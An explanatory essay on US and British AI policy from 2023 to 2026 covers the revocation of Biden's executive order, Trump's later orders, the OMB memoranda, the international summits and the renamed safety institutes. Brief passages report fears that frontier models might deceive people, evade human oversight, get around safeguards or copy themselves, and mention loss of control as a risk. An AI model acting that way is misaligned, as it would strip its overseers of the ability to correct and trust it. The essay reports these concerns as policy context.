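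The measures on frontier models were easier to undo than those on present harms. Companies had to report only because the order required it, and no older law would oblige them to continue once the order was revoked. If the housing department withdrew its guidance, tenants would lose a helpful explanation of the law, but the Fair Housing Act would still protect them.

M-24-10 was partly based on laws passed by Congress. A 2020 law required OMB to issue guidance on government AI, and a 2022 law required agencies to publish inventories of the AI they used. A new administration could drop the discrimination tests and the opt-out by memorandum, but the 2022 law would still require agencies to publish the inventories.

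## How the order was revoked and replaced in 2025

At a rally in Iowa in December 2023, little more than a month after Biden signed Order 14110, Donald Trump promised to cancel it and to ban the use of AI to censor Americans (The Washington Times, 2024). In its platform of July 8, 2024, the Republican Party (2024) called the order "dangerous" and complained that it "hinders AI Innovation, and imposes Radical Leftwing ideas". The party named no provisions there, but the complaint about innovation best fits the reporting duty for frontier developers, and the complaint about "Leftwing ideas" best fits the sections on civil rights.

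### The case for repeal

Republicans in Congress were more specific and focused on the Defense Production Act. According to Axios (2023), Cathy McMorris Rodgers, who chaired the House Energy and Commerce Committee, found Biden inconsistent because he had used the act to demand reports on AI but not to speed up environmental permits for chip production.

At the March 2024 hearing recorded in the House Committee on Oversight and Accountability's *White House Overreach on AI* (2024), chair Nancy Mace warned that the companies' reports could become a "target list" for foreign spies, since the government had a poor record of keeping hackers out of its computers. Her worry was reasonable because the reports had to describe how companies protected their model weights, though the order did not ask for the weights themselves.

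Adam Thierer, who testified at the hearing for the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, also attacked the provisions on present harms. He thought the order's open-ended language about algorithmic discrimination and its encouragement of the Federal Trade Commission could lead to a new regulatory regime that Congress had never authorized. Mehra similarly objected that Biden presented AI both as a speculative future threat and as a contributor to current problems, such as job losses, that had no direct connection to national security. These critics were not asking Biden to shift attention from one kind of harm to the other.

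Later events have supported Jennifer Huddleston's objection more than any other. In testimony published by her employer, the Cato Institute, she warned people not to assume that only those who shared their views would use such powers. Hegseth's threat against Anthropic in 2026 was an example of what she feared.

The industry group NetChoice, whose members include Google, Meta and Amazon, told TIME that the order put complex burdens on small businesses. That complaint hardly fits the reporting duty, which Commerce expected to apply to 15 companies at most. Amba Kak of the AI Now Institute replied that scrapping the order would "feel like going back to ground zero". Ami Fields-Meyer, who had worked on the order in the White House, summed up Trump's message on AI as "You're on your own".

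TIME also reported a poll by the AI Policy Institute, which favors regulation. In the poll, 75% of both Democrats and Republicans preferred a careful approach to AI over racing to be first. The question didn't mention the order, so the poll is weak evidence that voters wanted to keep it.

### Two orders in the first week

Trump revoked Biden's order on January 20, 2025, a few hours after taking office. The revocation is one line, Section 2(ggg) of Executive Order 14148, the White House's *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (2025). According to the White House's later *Additional Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions*, Order 14148 rescinded 78 of Biden's orders and memoranda. Its statement of purpose covers diversity programs, the border, climate policy and the economy, but does not mention AI. It also revoked Order 14091, the February 2023 racial equity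 order that had defined algorithmic discrimination.

Three days later Trump signed Executive Order 14179 (Federal Register, 2025), which set out his AI policy. He wrote that American AI must be "free from ideological bias or engineered social agendas", and that the country's aim was to sustain its "global AI dominance" in order to promote human flourishing, economic competitiveness and national security. Kak had criticized the phrase "human flourishing" in the Republican platform as a subtle departure from human rights and civil liberties.

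The order had three practical parts:

- White House officials had to review everything agencies had done under Biden's order. Agencies then had to suspend, revise or rescind whatever conflicted with the new policy, as far as the law allowed.
- The White House budget office, OMB, had 60 days to revise M-24-10, Biden's memorandum on the government's own AI, and a companion memorandum on buying AI.
- Presidential advisers had 180 days to write an AI action plan.

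Eric Gastfriend of Americans for Responsible Innovation, a nonprofit, told Fortune (2025) that the order was "a placeholder" until the administration had a full strategy. He said agencies had already frozen their work on Biden's AI policies.

The revocation ended Biden's instructions but did not automatically cancel everything agencies had done under them. The health department's rule on decision tools and the regulators' rule on home-valuation software were based on older statutes, and both took effect later in 2025. Trump also told Congress in March that the national emergency over foreign hacking remained in effect. Biden had used that emergency to justify his proposed rule for cloud companies.

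Guidance was much easier to remove. In May 2025 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau withdrew 67 guidance documents, including its 2024 advice on background checks. A tenant rejected because of someone else's eviction record can still dispute the error but can no longer cite that advice. Trump had also revoked a 1965 order against job discrimination by federal contractors, which removed much of the law covered by the Labor Department's guide to AI in contractors' hiring.

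### The order against disparate-impact liability

On April 23, 2025, Trump signed Executive Order 14281, which made it federal policy to eliminate disparate-impact liability as far as possible. Under this doctrine, a rule that treats everyone alike can still be unlawful if it shuts out one group much more than others without a good enough reason. Nobody has to prove that the employer or landlord meant to discriminate.

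Suppose a warehouse company uses software to choose applicants for interviews. The software picks 250 of 500 white applicants, or 50%, and 60 of 200 Black applicants, or 30%. The rate for Black applicants is 0.6 times the rate for white applicants (0.30 ÷ 0.50). Federal agencies have long treated a ratio below four fifths, or 0.8, as a rough warning sign, so this result would call for an explanation.

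The software prefers people who live near the warehouse because they have tended to stay longer in the job. The company can defend itself by showing that this preference is related to the job and necessary for its business. An applicant can still win by showing that another method would serve the company as well with less effect on Black applicants, and that the company refuses to use it. One such method might be asking people whether they can reliably get to work.

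The doctrine matters especially for AI because developers rarely write down an intention to discriminate, and often have none. The health care algorithm that underestimated Black patients' needs used no data on race. A lawsuit that had to prove intent would probably have failed, even though the harm was measurable.

Trump argued that the doctrine creates a nearly insurmountable presumption of discrimination wherever groups have different results, and that it pushes businesses to balance their staff by race to avoid lawsuits. The second concern is more plausible. An employer who fears a lawsuit may watch the racial totals too closely, although federal law has forbidden adjusting test scores by race since 1991. But employers can overcome the presumption, as the warehouse company's possible defense shows.

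A president cannot repeal the disparate-impact doctrine where Congress has written it into law, as it has for employment. Trump instead told agencies to give such cases low priority. The Associated Press reported that the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which handles job discrimination complaints, planned to close its pending disparate-impact complaints by the end of September 2025.

Workers can still sue on their own if they can afford to. In May 2025 a federal judge in California let applicants over 40 join a nationwide age-discrimination case against Workday, whose software many employers use to screen candidates.

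People harmed by police software have fewer legal options. In December the Justice Department repealed its disparate-impact rules for organizations that receive its money, which include many police departments. The Supreme Court had ruled in 2001 that private citizens could not sue to enforce such rules, so only federal officials could enforce them.

### "Woke AI" and the NIST framework

In July, Trump issued his own rules on bias in AI in Executive Order 14319, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*. The order limits which large language models federal agencies may buy. The models' answers must be truthful about facts and acknowledge uncertainty. Developers must not deliberately build partisan or ideological judgments into the answers, unless the user asks for them or can easily see them.

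Trump's examples included an image generator that had changed the race or sex of historical figures, such as popes and America's founders. In February 2024, Google stopped its Gemini model from making pictures of people after it had made similar errors, including depicting Nazi-era soldiers as racially diverse.

Biden and Trump both treated bias in AI as a harm, but meant nearly opposite things by it. For Biden, a system was biased if it gave some groups unjustifiably worse results. Trump was worried about what developers do to a model in the name of diversity. His order covers chatbots that agencies buy, and does not help people wrongly scored by a benefits program. Vendors can also meet its neutrality requirement fairly easily, by disclosing documents such as the model's standing instructions or test results.

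The White House published *America's AI Action Plan* on the same day, July 23. According to a hearing document from the House Science Committee (2026), the president's science office led the work and drew on more than 10,000 public comments. One of the plan's recommendations was that NIST remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion from its AI risk framework.

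The effect of this instruction depends on how NIST carries it out. The framework uses the phrase "diversity, equity, inclusion" mainly when discussing who should work on AI risk. Its advice to manage harmful bias is separate, so NIST could keep that advice and still comply with the plan's wording. But companies that read the instruction could reasonably conclude that the government no longer cares whether they test for bias.

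### The order against state laws

With federal rules gone or weaker, state laws mattered more. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. On December 11, Trump tried to limit those laws another way, with Executive Order 14365. He argued that fifty different sets of rules would be hard to follow, particularly for start-ups, and called for a single "minimally burdensome" national standard. Counsel Stack's *Definitions* reprints the full order in its legal notes.

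An executive order can't cancel a state law, so this one relies on lawsuits and federal funding. The attorney general had to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. The Commerce Department had to list the most onerous ones, and states with listed laws could lose some federal broadband funding. The Federal Trade Commission had to explain when its ban on deceptive business practices overrides state laws that require changes to a model's "truthful outputs".

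Trump named only one state, Colorado, whose 2024 law requires companies to take reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination in important decisions such as hiring, lending and housing. He wrote that the law "may even force AI models to produce false results" to avoid a "differential treatment or impact" on protected groups.

This could happen in principle. If two groups repay loans at different rates, a lender that wants equal approval rates may have to ignore part of what its model predicts. But Colorado's definition covers only *unlawful* differential treatment or impact, and Trump's quotation leaves out the word "unlawful". Correcting bias can also make a model more accurate. If the health algorithm had predicted illness instead of cost, for example, its results would have been truer as well as fairer.

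The December order also threatened laws on catastrophic risk. It directed the Commerce Department to identify state laws that unconstitutionally force developers to disclose information. Three months earlier, California had passed a law requiring the largest developers to publish their plans for managing catastrophic risk and to report serious safety incidents. The law covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, the same threshold as in Biden's order.

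At the same time, Trump told the Federal Communications Commission to consider a national reporting standard for AI models that would override the states' rules. He had ended an earlier federal reporting requirement less than a year before.

### Frontier models after the revocation

After Trump revoked Biden's order, no federal rule required frontier developers to report their training plans, security measures or test results. TIME wrote in 2024 that repeal might make little immediate difference to national security, because most leading companies had promised at an international summit to share safety information voluntarily. That was probably right about those companies, but they could drop their promises. The government also lost its means of questioning developers and owners of large computing clusters that had made no such promise.

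The AI Safety Institute continued under a new name. WIRED reported in March 2025 that new instructions to its outside research partners had dropped the terms "AI safety" and "AI fairness" and added a request to reduce "ideological bias". On June 3, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. He said censorship and regulation had been used "under the guise of national security", and that innovators would no longer be limited by such standards.

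The center's assignments departed less from the old institute's work than Lutnick's language did. Like the old institute, it would make voluntary agreements with developers and test their models for "demonstrable risks" in cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. It would also examine foreign models and oppose foreign regulations that burdened American companies. Its assignments did not include discrimination, though the old institute had not published an evaluation of it either.

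Cooperation with the companies continued. In September 2025 OpenAI described how the center's testers had found two security flaws in its ChatGPT agent, a version of the chatbot that can operate a computer. An attacker who combined them could have taken over the computer the agent was using and impersonated the user on other websites. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day. That month the center also published tests of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek, which covered software security and how often the models repeated misleading claims from the Chinese government.

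The Action Plan gave the center more to do. Its writers warned that the most powerful systems might soon create new national security risks, including cyberattacks and chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons. These were their main recommendations on such risks:

| Subject | Recommendation |
|---|---|
| Frontier models | The center should test them for national security risks, in partnership with their developers |
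| Foreign models | Officials should look for security flaws and hidden influence in rival countries' AI |
| Biological weapons | Federally funded researchers should buy synthetic DNA only from companies that screen orders and customers, and those companies should share information about suspicious customers |
| Cyberattacks | A new center should share warnings about AI-related threats among operators of critical infrastructure |
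| Understanding and control | The Defense Department's research agency should lead work on how models reach their results and how to control them |

Much of this closely resembles Section 4 of Biden's order. The plan treated control mainly as a matter of reliability, noting that the military can't easily use a system whose behavior it can't predict. It recommended no compulsory tests or reports for developers. The government was still studying much the same catastrophic risks, but without such requirements it again needed companies' consent to see their unreleased models.

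### From M-24-10 to M-25-21

On April 3, 2025, ten days after Trump's deadline, OMB replaced M-24-10 with M-25-21, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025). In the new memorandum, OMB director Russell Vought told agencies to remove "unnecessary and bureaucratic requirements" and adopt AI faster, while maintaining "strong safeguards for civil rights, civil liberties, and privacy".

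The 2025 policy merged rights-impacting and safety-impacting AI into one class, "high-impact AI". AI is high-impact if its output is a principal basis for a decision or action that significantly affects critical infrastructure, strategic assets, health and safety, people's rights, or their access to things such as housing or government benefits. An agency that cannot meet the minimum safeguards still has to stop using the system.

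| Safeguard | M-24-10 (2024) | M-25-21 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Testing before use | Required | Required |
| Impact assessment | Required, and benefits had to meaningfully outweigh risks | Required, and an official must sign to accept the risk |
| Review by someone outside the development team | Required | Required |
| Discrimination | Separate testing and monitoring for unequal results | Part of the general assessment and monitoring, with a focus on unlawful discrimination |
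| Telling people about a decision against them | Required | Dropped |
| Choosing a human alternative | Required where practicable | Dropped, except in some pilot programs |
| Human review and appeal | Required where practicable | Required "when appropriate" |
| Deadline | December 1, 2024 | April 3, 2026 |

Friedler and Selbst (2025), in *The OMB Artificial Intelligence Memoranda*, compared the two texts and found "a surprising degree of continuity". Sorelle Friedler had worked on the first memorandum in the Biden White House, so she had some reason to see its influence in the second, but the texts support the finding. They share much of their wording, the definition of AI and the system of chief AI officers.

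This is partly because two acts of Congress required a memorandum of this kind, and partly because Trump himself had signed an order on trustworthy government AI in 2020, which neither he nor Biden revoked.

Vought's version is about a third shorter, at roughly 9,700 words. Friedler and Selbst concede that this makes some cuts hard to interpret, because he may have made them either to save space or to change the policy. They see a clearer purpose in his removal of notice and opt-outs for individuals and of explicit language about equity.

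The loss of notice also weakens the right to appeal that Vought kept. Suppose an agency's software wrongly flags a woman's disability claim as suspicious, and an official rejects it. She can ask a person to review the decision, but M-25-21 doesn't require anyone to tell her that software was involved. She may spend her appeal arguing about her medical records when the mistake was in the software's data.

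Vought also removed election systems and various educational uses, such as cheating detection, from the list of uses that agencies must presume to be high-impact. Software that controls access to education can still meet the general definition of high-impact, but an agency now has to decide for itself whether it does. Face matching and crime forecasting by federal law enforcement stayed on the list.

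The new memorandum exempts small, temporary pilot programs if the chief AI officer approves them. An April fact sheet quoted by MeriTalk describes these officers as "change agents and AI advocates". They were already responsible for both promoting AI and checking it, and the administration was now telling them it preferred promotion.

### Whether Trump abolished the whole agenda

People often describe 2025 as the year Trump abolished Biden's AI safety agenda. This is true of the order itself, but not of everything agencies had built under it:

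| Product of Biden's order | Position at the end of 2025 |
|---|---|
| Compulsory reports from developers | Ended |
| Draft rule on quarterly reports | Never finished |
| AI Safety Institute | Renamed, with a narrower range of subjects |
| Testing agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic | Still in use |
| Screening of synthetic DNA | Still federal policy, under new orders |
| Safeguards for the government's own AI | Mostly kept, in a new memorandum |
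| Consumer bureau's advice on background checks | Withdrawn |
| Health and mortgage rules | In effect |
| Ruling on AI voices in robocalls | In effect |

On frontier models, the administration kept most of the subjects the order had covered but removed the mandatory requirements. On present harms, it rejected in particular the idea that unequal results can be unlawful without intent to discriminate. It was much less hostile to action on harms that conservatives also cared about.

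The clearest example is the Take It Down Act, which Trump signed on May 19, 2025, after the House passed it 409 to 2. The act makes it a federal crime to knowingly publish intimate images of people without their consent, including realistic AI-made fakes, with up to two years in prison if the victim is an adult and three if the victim is a child. Websites and apps that host users' content had a year to set up a system for removing such images within 48 hours of a valid request, and the Federal Trade Commission can penalize those that don't comply.

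The Take It Down Act went well beyond Biden's order, which had asked only for a report and guidance on preventing such images. Because the Act is a statute, a later president cannot revoke it. Mace, who had called the order's reporting duty illegal, had also introduced a bill against AI-made pornography.

Digital rights groups such as the Electronic Frontier Foundation objected that 48 hours is too short to check a complaint, and that companies will remove lawful material to be safe. Trump gave them some reason to worry in March, when he told Congress that he would use the law for himself and that nobody got treated worse online. The criminal provisions are easier to defend. They cover threats to publish as well as publication, so the abusive partner in Harris's London speech could now go to prison for the threat alone.

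## How Britain and the later summits changed the balance

Governments held three more summits after Bletchley, in Seoul, Paris and New Delhi. Catastrophic risk remained prominent at Seoul but received less attention at the next two. Present harms mostly didn't gain from this decline, because the hosts focused on economic growth and wider access to AI instead. This is evidence against the claim civil society groups made in 2023 that catastrophic risk was crowding out present harms.

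### Seoul adds innovation and inclusivity

South Korea and Britain chaired the AI Seoul Summit on May 21 and 22, 2024. In the Seoul Declaration, leaders of ten countries and the European Union called safety, innovation and inclusivity "interrelated goals". The next day, ministers from 27 countries and the EU agreed on a longer statement. The Australian Government's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024) contains both texts. China had agreed to the Bletchley Declaration but did not agree to either Seoul text.

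The ministers wrote that it was imperative to guard against "the full spectrum of AI risks", which was almost Harris's phrase, but the risks they described in detail were all catastrophic. A frontier model might meaningfully help terrorists or other non-state groups to make chemical or biological weapons, or it might evade human oversight by deceiving people, getting around its safeguards or copying itself without permission. These descriptions were more specific than anything in the Bletchley Declaration. The ministers also planned to work out the thresholds at which such risks would become severe, and hoped to have proposals ready for the next summit.

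The ministers at Seoul used "inclusivity" mainly to mean sharing AI's benefits through education, digital skills and joint research with developing countries, rather than protecting civil rights. They mentioned human rights and privacy, but the words "bias" and "discrimination" do not appear in the Seoul texts. A tenant rejected because of faulty screening software needs a way to correct the error, which better digital literacy would not provide.

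The most concrete result was a pledge by 16 companies, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, to publish how they assess the risks of their frontier models and which risks they would consider "intolerable". According to The Star's *16 top AI firms make new safety commitments at Seoul summit* (2024), they also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks down. At Bletchley, companies had agreed only to support testing. The Seoul pledge was still voluntary, and each company would set its own thresholds and judge whether it had crossed them. But Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Seoul Summit* lists the Chinese developer Zhipu among the signatories, so the pledge reached at least one company in a country whose government had not joined the ministers.

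### Paris and the two refusals

France called the next meeting, in February 2025, the AI Action Summit. The Seoul leaders had already used that title in May 2024, so the change of emphasis began before Donald Trump won the US election.

More than 60 countries and international bodies signed the summit's statement on "inclusive and sustainable" AI. HCAMag's *Over 60 signatories push for 'inclusive, open' approach to AI* summarizes its priorities, which included avoiding market concentration, creating a good future for workers, and making AI sustainable for people and the planet. "Safe" is one of seven adjectives in the same list, between "ethical" and "secure". The summit was also the first in the series to discuss how much energy AI uses.

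Vice President JD Vance described the change more directly on February 11, when he told the summit that he had not come "to talk about AI safety", which he noted had been the title of an earlier conference. He said he had come to talk about opportunity, and that "hand-wringing about safety" would not win the future. The Journal took this as a derisive reference to Harris's 2023 speech, although Harris had found the Bletchley idea of safety too narrow.

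Vance's main target was "excessive regulation", especially in Europe, according to AP's *JD Vance rails against 'excessive regulation' of AI at Paris summit* (2025). He also warned that countries buying cheap technology from authoritarian governments risked letting those governments "seize your information infrastructure", DW reported. He promised that American AI would be "free from ideological bias", meaning the kind of bias Trump objected to, which had little to do with unequal treatment by software.

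The United States and Britain declined to sign the Paris statement but gave different reasons. American officials reportedly disliked the words "sustainable and inclusive" (The Independent, *UK and US have refused to sign ‘inclusive’ AI declaration at summit*). The British government said it agreed with much of the text, but Twycross (2025), a culture minister, wrote to a member of the House of Lords that the statement had not given "enough practical clarity on global governance" or dealt sufficiently with harder questions about national security. Britain did sign separate agreements on sustainability and cybersecurity at the summit.

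Britain's stated objection was that the Paris summit had neglected the subjects Britain had put first at Bletchley. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute told the BBC that it was difficult to pinpoint what the government disagreed with. Others suspected that ministers wanted to please Trump and avoid tariffs, which Downing Street denied. Queen Mary University of London's *The UK in the AI regulation debate* also questions that explanation and looks for causes in Britain's own politics. The government was already treating AI mainly as a source of growth, so it may not have needed much outside persuasion.

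### New Delhi

India's AI Impact Summit, from February 16 to 21, 2026, was the first in the series in a developing country. Its themes were "People, Planet and Progress", and its declaration has seven "chakras", or pillars:

- sharing access to AI resources
- economic growth and social good
- secure and trusted AI
- science
- access for social empowerment
- skills
- energy efficiency and resilience

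Eighty-eight countries and organizations had endorsed the declaration when it came out. India's Ministry of External Affairs (2026) later published a list of 92 endorsers, including the United States, Britain, China and Russia.

So many governments could agree partly because the text commits them to little. The word "voluntary" appears ten times, while "risk", "safety", "bias" and "discrimination" never appear. The section on secure and trusted AI comes closest to addressing frontier risk. In it, the signatories wrote that a deeper understanding of "potential security aspects" remained important, and pointed to voluntary measures led by industry. The US government could accept this far more easily than a text that might lead to regulation. In his speech at the summit, Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, rejected centralized oversight of AI and urged countries to build on American technology.

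*India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (Nolan, 2026) describes two voluntary commitments by AI companies. The first was to publish anonymized data on how people use their systems, which could help researchers study the effect on jobs. The second was to improve testing in underrepresented languages and cultural settings. This addresses a present harm, since a health chatbot that is accurate in English but not in Yoruba gives Yoruba speakers worse advice. It could also help with misuse, because a model may refuse a dangerous request in English but answer it in a language its developer tested less.

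But the companies promised nothing at New Delhi about withholding a dangerous model. Mark Brakel of the Future of Life Institute complained that people had discussed child safety, national security and loss of control "in the corridors with greater urgency than ever", but none had reached the official outcome. His list includes both a present harm and a catastrophic risk. The Indian government expected more than $200 billion of investment in AI and related technology within two years, and some policymakers told Nolan that the event felt more like a trade fair than diplomacy.

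techUK (2026), which represents British technology companies, described the whole series as a move "from existential risk to strategic deployment". Britain had moved too. Before New Delhi its government announced that it would champion growth, jobs and better public services there.

### From AI Safety Institute to AI Security Institute

On February 14, 2025, three days after Vance's speech, the British technology secretary, Peter Kyle, renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. Its priorities would be chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, and crimes such as fraud and child sexual abuse. According to the UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, the institute "will not focus on bias or freedom of speech". Kyle also said its work "won't change". Ten days later, in *AI Security Institute*, Kyle (2025) told Parliament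 that the new name better reflected the priorities the team had "always focussed on".

This was not quite accurate, because the institute had a program on effects on society, led by the Oxford neuroscientist Chris Summerfield, and had developed its own test for bias. The AI Safety Institute (2024) describes how researchers invented profiles of teenagers with different interests and personalities. They had a language model act as each teenager's friend and recommend a career, then changed the teenager's sex or the parents' jobs to see whether the advice changed.

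One of these imaginary teenagers liked French and history:

| Recommended career | Affluent parents | Less affluent parents |
|---|---|---|
| Diplomat | 93% | 13% |
| Historian | 4% | 74% |

Many earlier tests had looked for prejudice in a model's wording. The researchers wanted a test where bias could affect what someone eventually earned, which is closer to the harms that Harris and the civil society groups described. The test was a demonstration, though, and the published example covers one profile and an unnamed model. The team also repeated an earlier study of image generators and found that newer ones still produced stereotypes. When asked for "a poor white person", some drew people whose faces were mostly not white.

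Kyle was right that bias had never been the institute's main subject. Most of its early published work was on cyberattacks, weapons, weak safeguards and AI agents (systems that carry out tasks with little human help). By February 2024, the researchers studying AI's effects on society were already turning toward its effects on people's psychology and beliefs.

The renamed institute kept the present harms that the police deal with but dropped those that usually end in a discrimination complaint. Criminals were already using AI for fraud and to make images of child sexual abuse, and a new team would study both with the Home Office, Britain's interior ministry. Loss of control also remained in the institute's remit, despite the new name. In a letter to the chair of a parliamentary committee, Kyle (2025) warned that risks might come from "the models themselves" as well as from people misusing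 them.

Birtwistle told The Independent he was "deeply concerned" that bias had been explicitly removed from the institute's remit. He said it was unclear whether the government still had a plan for the harms it had promised to tackle through the institute.

In mid-2026 the AI Security Institute published work on using frontier models to find faults in its own cloud systems, and on how much better AI agents perform when testers allow them more computing power. On June 30 it announced a joint statement with Germany on the safety and security of advanced AI. It still researches society, and its review of trends in late 2025 covered political persuasion and people's use of chatbots for emotional support. These are different questions from whether a model gives poorer teenagers worse advice.

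### One report, cited by both sides

Kyle took his warning about the models themselves from the *International AI Safety Report*, the scientific review led by Yoshua Bengio that governments had agreed on at Bletchley. Critics of the renaming cited the same report's finding that AI systems can amplify social and political biases and cause "concrete harm", in a statement printed in UKAuthority's *AI Safety Institute becomes AI Security Institute*.

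Both could do so because Bengio's team defined the subject by the technology, general-purpose AI, rather than by the size of the harm. The first full edition, in January 2025, divided the risks into three groups. Malicious use included sexual deepfakes as well as biological weapons. Malfunctions included unreliable answers, bias and loss of control. Systemic risks included job losses and harm to privacy and the environment. Grouping bias with loss of control recalls the 2023 British discussion paper, which had called discrimination "a kind of alignment problem".

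The report described bias as a well-established harm, while experts disagreed widely about loss of control, with some calling it implausible and others likely. The harms with the strongest evidence were therefore not always those with the worst possible outcomes.

The second edition appeared in February 2026, shortly before the New Delhi summit. It narrowed the subject to "emerging risks" at the frontier of AI capabilities. It had separate sections on manipulation, cyberattacks, weapons, reliability, loss of control, jobs, human autonomy and crime using AI-generated content, but no longer had any on bias, privacy or the environment. The evidence on weapons had grown since 2023. Several developers had added safeguards to new models in 2025 because they could not rule out, after testing, that the models would help novices make biological weapons.

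The report still covers both kinds of risk, and covers them better than any summit declaration does. But its second edition, much like the renamed institute, kept crime and dropped discrimination as a separate subject.

### Did the other forums deal with the rest?

Kyle wrote that his department was handling bias elsewhere. British officials had made the same argument in 2023 about bias, misinformation and mass automation. By late 2026 the forums and British policies they relied on had produced the following:

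| Forum or policy | Result | Legal force |
|---|---|---|
| G7 Hiroshima process | Code of conduct for developers of advanced AI, with public reports by companies | Voluntary |
| OECD, which absorbed the Global Partnership on AI in 2024 | Revised AI principles that address misinformation | Not binding |
| Council of Europe | Treaty on AI, human rights, democracy and the rule of law | Binding on countries that ratify it, once in force |
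| Britain's Fairness Innovation Challenge | A little over £465,000 for projects to reduce bias | None |

The treaty is the most important of these. Parties must protect equality and privacy in the use of AI and give people a way to challenge serious violations of their rights. Britain and the United States both signed it on September 5, 2024, the day it opened for signature. By October 2026 it had 21 signatories, according to the Dutch government's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*. Only the European Union had ratified it, in May 2026.

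The treaty needs five ratifications, at least three of them from member states of the Council of Europe. It then takes effect on the first day of the month after three more months have passed. Because the EU is not a member state, the four ratifications still needed must include three from members. Even if all four came in December 2026, the treaty would not apply until April 2027.

The treaty on rights also leaves countries considerable freedom in how they apply it to private companies. Norway has declared that it will apply the treaty's main duties to them, while Ukraine has chosen to take "other appropriate measures". The EU intends to rely largely on its existing AI Act. Eight of the countries that discussed frontier risk at Bletchley, including China, Kenya and Nigeria, belonged at the time to none of the forums that British officials had named. None of the eight has signed the treaty,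 so it has not brought them into the discussion of bias.

Britain dealt somewhat better with specific abuses than with bias in general. Parliament made it a crime to share sexual deepfakes without consent, and later to create them. The Online Safety Act, which became law a week before Bletchley, also made it an offense to send information one knows to be false with intent to cause non-trivial psychological or physical harm. But the offense doesn't cover people who believe the false information they send, and much misinformation comes from them.

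Mass automation received the least attention. Ministers at the Seoul summit welcomed efforts to retrain workers, and the New Delhi signatories "took note" of voluntary principles on retraining. Neither text commits a government to pay for retraining or to support people who lose their jobs.

The division of labor therefore produced principles and a treaty, but not yet an international rule that someone harmed by biased software could rely on. The critics of 2023 had good reason to doubt that other forums would fill the gap. But the narrow agenda didn't bring Britain a law on frontier models either. The Labour government promised in July 2024 to place requirements on developers of the most powerful models, as Kyle had demanded while in opposition, and then delayed its bill. A year later Twycross wrote only that ministers were "clear in our ambition to bring forward AI legislation". Kyle left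 the post in September 2025 without introducing any such legislation.

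## How frontier-model review returned in 2026 and where present harms were handled

On June 2, 2026, about 16 months after revoking Biden's order, President Trump signed one that invites AI developers to show the government their most capable models before release. The order followed gains in the models' ability to hack. It did not address discrimination, which the White House left largely to states and courts.

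### From Mythos to a canceled signing

In April 2026 Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to beat a small, weakly defended test network used by the UK AI Security Institute. A model that finds software flaws helps whoever gets it first. A power grid owner who has it a month before criminals do can use that month to find and fix flaws. Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* (2026) described the June order as an attempt to strengthen the country's cyber defenses against what models like Mythos were revealing.

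Trump nearly signed an earlier version on May 21. He had invited technology executives to the Oval Office, then canceled because he disliked parts of the text. Newsday quotes him as saying "We're leading China, we're leading everybody", and he did not want to get in the way of that lead.

The main known difference between the draft and the signed order is how long the government could have a model. Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026) reports that the period fell from 90 days to 30 and attributes the cut to industry complaints about overregulation. Ninety days is a long wait for companies that release new models every few months. Lennett's *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (2026) found the texts otherwise nearly identical, and both ruled out licensing. Officials had earlier talked of an "FDA for AI", named after the agency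 that approves new drugs, but neither version provided for one.

### What the June order set up

The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), or Executive Order 14409, gave officials 60 days to design the review. It has four steps:

1. **Benchmarking.** The Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps defend civilian networks, develop a classified way to measure how good a model is at hacking. They also set the level of ability that makes a model a "covered frontier model".
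2. **Designation.** The NSA's director decides whether a particular model has reached that level. A developer can ask about a model it is still working on.
3. **Access.** The developer may give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days.
4. **Trusted partners.** The developer and the government choose who else gets the model early, with the aim of protecting critical infrastructure.

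In the order's text, the 30 days come before the developer releases the model to *other trusted partners*, so the public might wait longer than 30 days. News reports often describe the period as a preview before public release.

Under Section 3(c), nothing in Section 3 authorizes a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". This limits what officials can do under Section 3 but doesn't remove their powers under other laws, a distinction that became important within two weeks.

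Much of the rest concerns defense. CISA had to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get cybersecurity tools, including covered models where appropriate. The Treasury had to form a clearinghouse with industry to coordinate how software flaws are found and fixes are distributed.

Section 4 directs the attorney general to prioritize prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers or to commit another crime during such a break-in. For fraud that involves a break-in, this is slightly firmer than Biden's order, which gave no department a specific task on fraud. Section 4 does not cover a criminal who clones a woman's voice and phones her parents for money, because he has not broken into a computer.

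### The 2023 duty and the 2026 review

| | Biden's reporting duty (2023) | Trump's review (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Computing power used in training, mainly more than 10²⁶ operations | Hacking ability above a classified level |
| Compulsion | Mandatory, under the Defense Production Act | Voluntary |
| What the government gets | Information about training, security and test results | The model itself, for up to 30 days |
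| When | From the planning of a training run | Shortly before release to trusted partners |
| Lead agencies | Commerce, with testing guidance from NIST | Treasury, NSA and CISA |
| Dangers covered | Biological weapons, hacking, use of tools, self-replication | Hacking |
| Publicity | Public thresholds and a draft rule open to comment, but confidential answers | Classified thresholds and an unpublished framework |

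The new trigger is better in one respect, because a benchmark measures the dangerous ability directly, while computing power is only a rough guide to what a model can do. A benchmark would also catch a small model that was very good at hacking. But officials need a model to test, so they may learn about it months later than they would have under Biden's order.

Covering only a single danger is harder to defend. A model that helped people design pathogens but was mediocre at hacking would not be a covered frontier model, even though Trump's own Action Plan had warned about biological weapons a year earlier. The former AI Safety Institute could still test such a model if its developer agreed. The June order also doesn't address whether a model deceives its operators or evades their control.

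### How voluntary it was

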